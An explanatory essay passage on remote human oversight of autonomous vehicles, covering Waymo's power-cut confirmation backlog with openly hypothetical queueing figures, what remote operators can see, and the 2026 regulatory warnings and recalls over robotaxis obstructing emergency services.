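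Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how requests for human confirmation delayed some of its cars during a large power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

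Waymo's account does not include the number of requests, staffing levels or waiting times, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every 200 minutes, which makes four requests a minute, and each answer takes 30 seconds. This would keep two people fully occupied, and the company has five on duty at a time. If the requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 6 per cent of them have to wait, and that the average wait across all requests is less than a second.

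Then the power fails, and 300 cars reach a dark traffic light within the same ten minutes. Each car sends one request for help, in addition to the normal requests.

| | Normal ten minutes | First ten minutes of the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that arrive | 40 | 340 |
| Requests that five people can answer | 100 | 100 |
| Requests still waiting at the end | Usually none | 240 |
| Wait for the last car to ask | Usually none | 24 minutes |

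This hardly changes the daily average. On a normal day, the requests take up 48 of the staff's 120 working hours, or 40 per cent. The extra 300 requests add two and a half hours, which raises the figure to 42 per cent. A manager who looked only at that number would conclude that the company had more than twice the staff it needed.

Past variation is also a poor guide. If the cars ask independently, the number of requests in ten minutes varies around 40 with a standard deviation of about 6, so 340 requests, about 47 standard deviations above the mean, should never occur. The requests are not independent here because the power cut is a common cause, like the careless rinse that froze several of an aircraft's sensors at once. Answering every request promptly would take 17 people, 12 more than the company normally needs.

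Answering a stranded robotaxi's request for help may not free it if other cars are in the way. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. A system that handles each car's request separately cannot determine that order.

Reducing the number of requests costs less than keeping 12 people idle. All 300 cars are sending the same request, so one answer could serve every car in the affected area. Waymo did something similar when it began sending its whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Sharing one answer removes the queue, but it also removes a human check, and a wrong answer would affect every car that received it.

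### What a remote person can see

A remote person can correct the robot only if they have evidence that doesn't depend on the software's mistaken interpretation. In the kitchen example, suppose the robot has mislabelled the metal bowl as plastic. If the person sees only the text "microwave the plastic bowl", they will approve it, and the proof's assumption that the person answers correctly will be false.

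The same thing would have happened in Tempe if a remote supervisor had seen only the software's picture of the road. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the screen would have shown a bicycle riding along the next lane, with no sign of danger. Three additions to the screen would each help in a different way.

| Addition | What it can reveal | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | Objects that the software has missed, misplaced or misclassified | Anything outside the camera's view or too dark for it |
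| Displayed uncertainty | A position that could be wrong by metres, or an object that fits two classes | Errors in which the software is confident |
| Status signals | Whether the robot is parked, waiting for an answer or lost, and how old its data is | A wrong status, such as "parked" for a robot in the road |

Raw video is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on the software's interpretation, but it can show much less than a person at the scene would see. In the Tempe recordings, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which is less time than the operator had needed to respond to an earlier alert. When police reconstructed the scene at the same hour of night, an officer in the car could see a person at the roadside from 194 m away.

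Video also arrives late. With a delay of half a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 7 m ahead of where the video shows it. Markey (2026), a US senator, investigated companies that run driverless cars and found that their standards differed for this delay and for the qualifications and location of their remote staff. He asked the national road safety regulator to open its own investigation.

Displaying uncertainty might have helped in Tempe, because the object's classification changed several times in three seconds. An "unidentified object, moving across the road" deserves more attention than a bicycle in the next lane. It would not help with the lidar estimators whose estimated region almost never contained the robot's true position, because the display would show low uncertainty around the wrong position.

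Status signals matter most when one person looks after many robots. A delivery robot that has stopped because it has arrived looks the same on a map as one that has stopped because it is lost, so the display should show why each robot stopped. It should also show when the last data arrived, since a frozen image of an empty pavement can make it seem safe to move. The wording of the robot's request matters too. "The signal is dark. Proceed as at a four-way stop?" encourages the operator to say yes, even if a police officer is standing in the junction with a hand raised. "What should the car do here?", shown beside live video, takes longer to answer but makes it easier for the operator to take the officer into account.

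### The July 2026 warning

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the defence that these were rare cases and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", meaning the cars lacked an ability they needed. It announced meetings with developers by the end of the month.

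The letter does not name companies, count incidents or set a standard for the cars to meet, so it gives little idea of how common the problem was. In one case, reported by Carrier Management (2026), a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that emergency service leaders had told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be getting worse.

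When a stopped car blocks a fire engine, the firefighter is the person nearby from the first table, but needs to move the car, which a stop button can't do. If that takes a remote operator, the firefighter's request waits in the same queue as all the others. A company could give such requests priority, provided that its staff can tell them apart from requests made because a car is unsure about a traffic cone.

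Waymo had already trained more than 35,000 emergency workers in person to deal with its cars. That training helps a firefighter who meets one, but the regulator was asking for cars that cause less trouble. According to IAFC's *The Washington Update* (2026), a bulletin from an association of fire chiefs, NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017, with sections on emergency services and remote assistance. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* describes a bill from late July that would require the regulator to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency services.

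The clearest changes by a company came in November, after further incidents. One Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a California freeway, and others drove into roadworks. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a recall. Rivers (2026) counts two recalls in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, each apparently covering the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, with 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The second concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for one of the recalls.

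Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the freeway incidents, and Rivers also cites the company's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The regulator's complaint could be justified even if that figure is right, because crash statistics do not include patients whose ambulances arrived late.

The recall over hand signals is also relevant to Waymo's remedy for power cuts, because police had to direct traffic by hand at some of the dark junctions in San Francisco. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop without asking anyone has to recognise the officer by itself.
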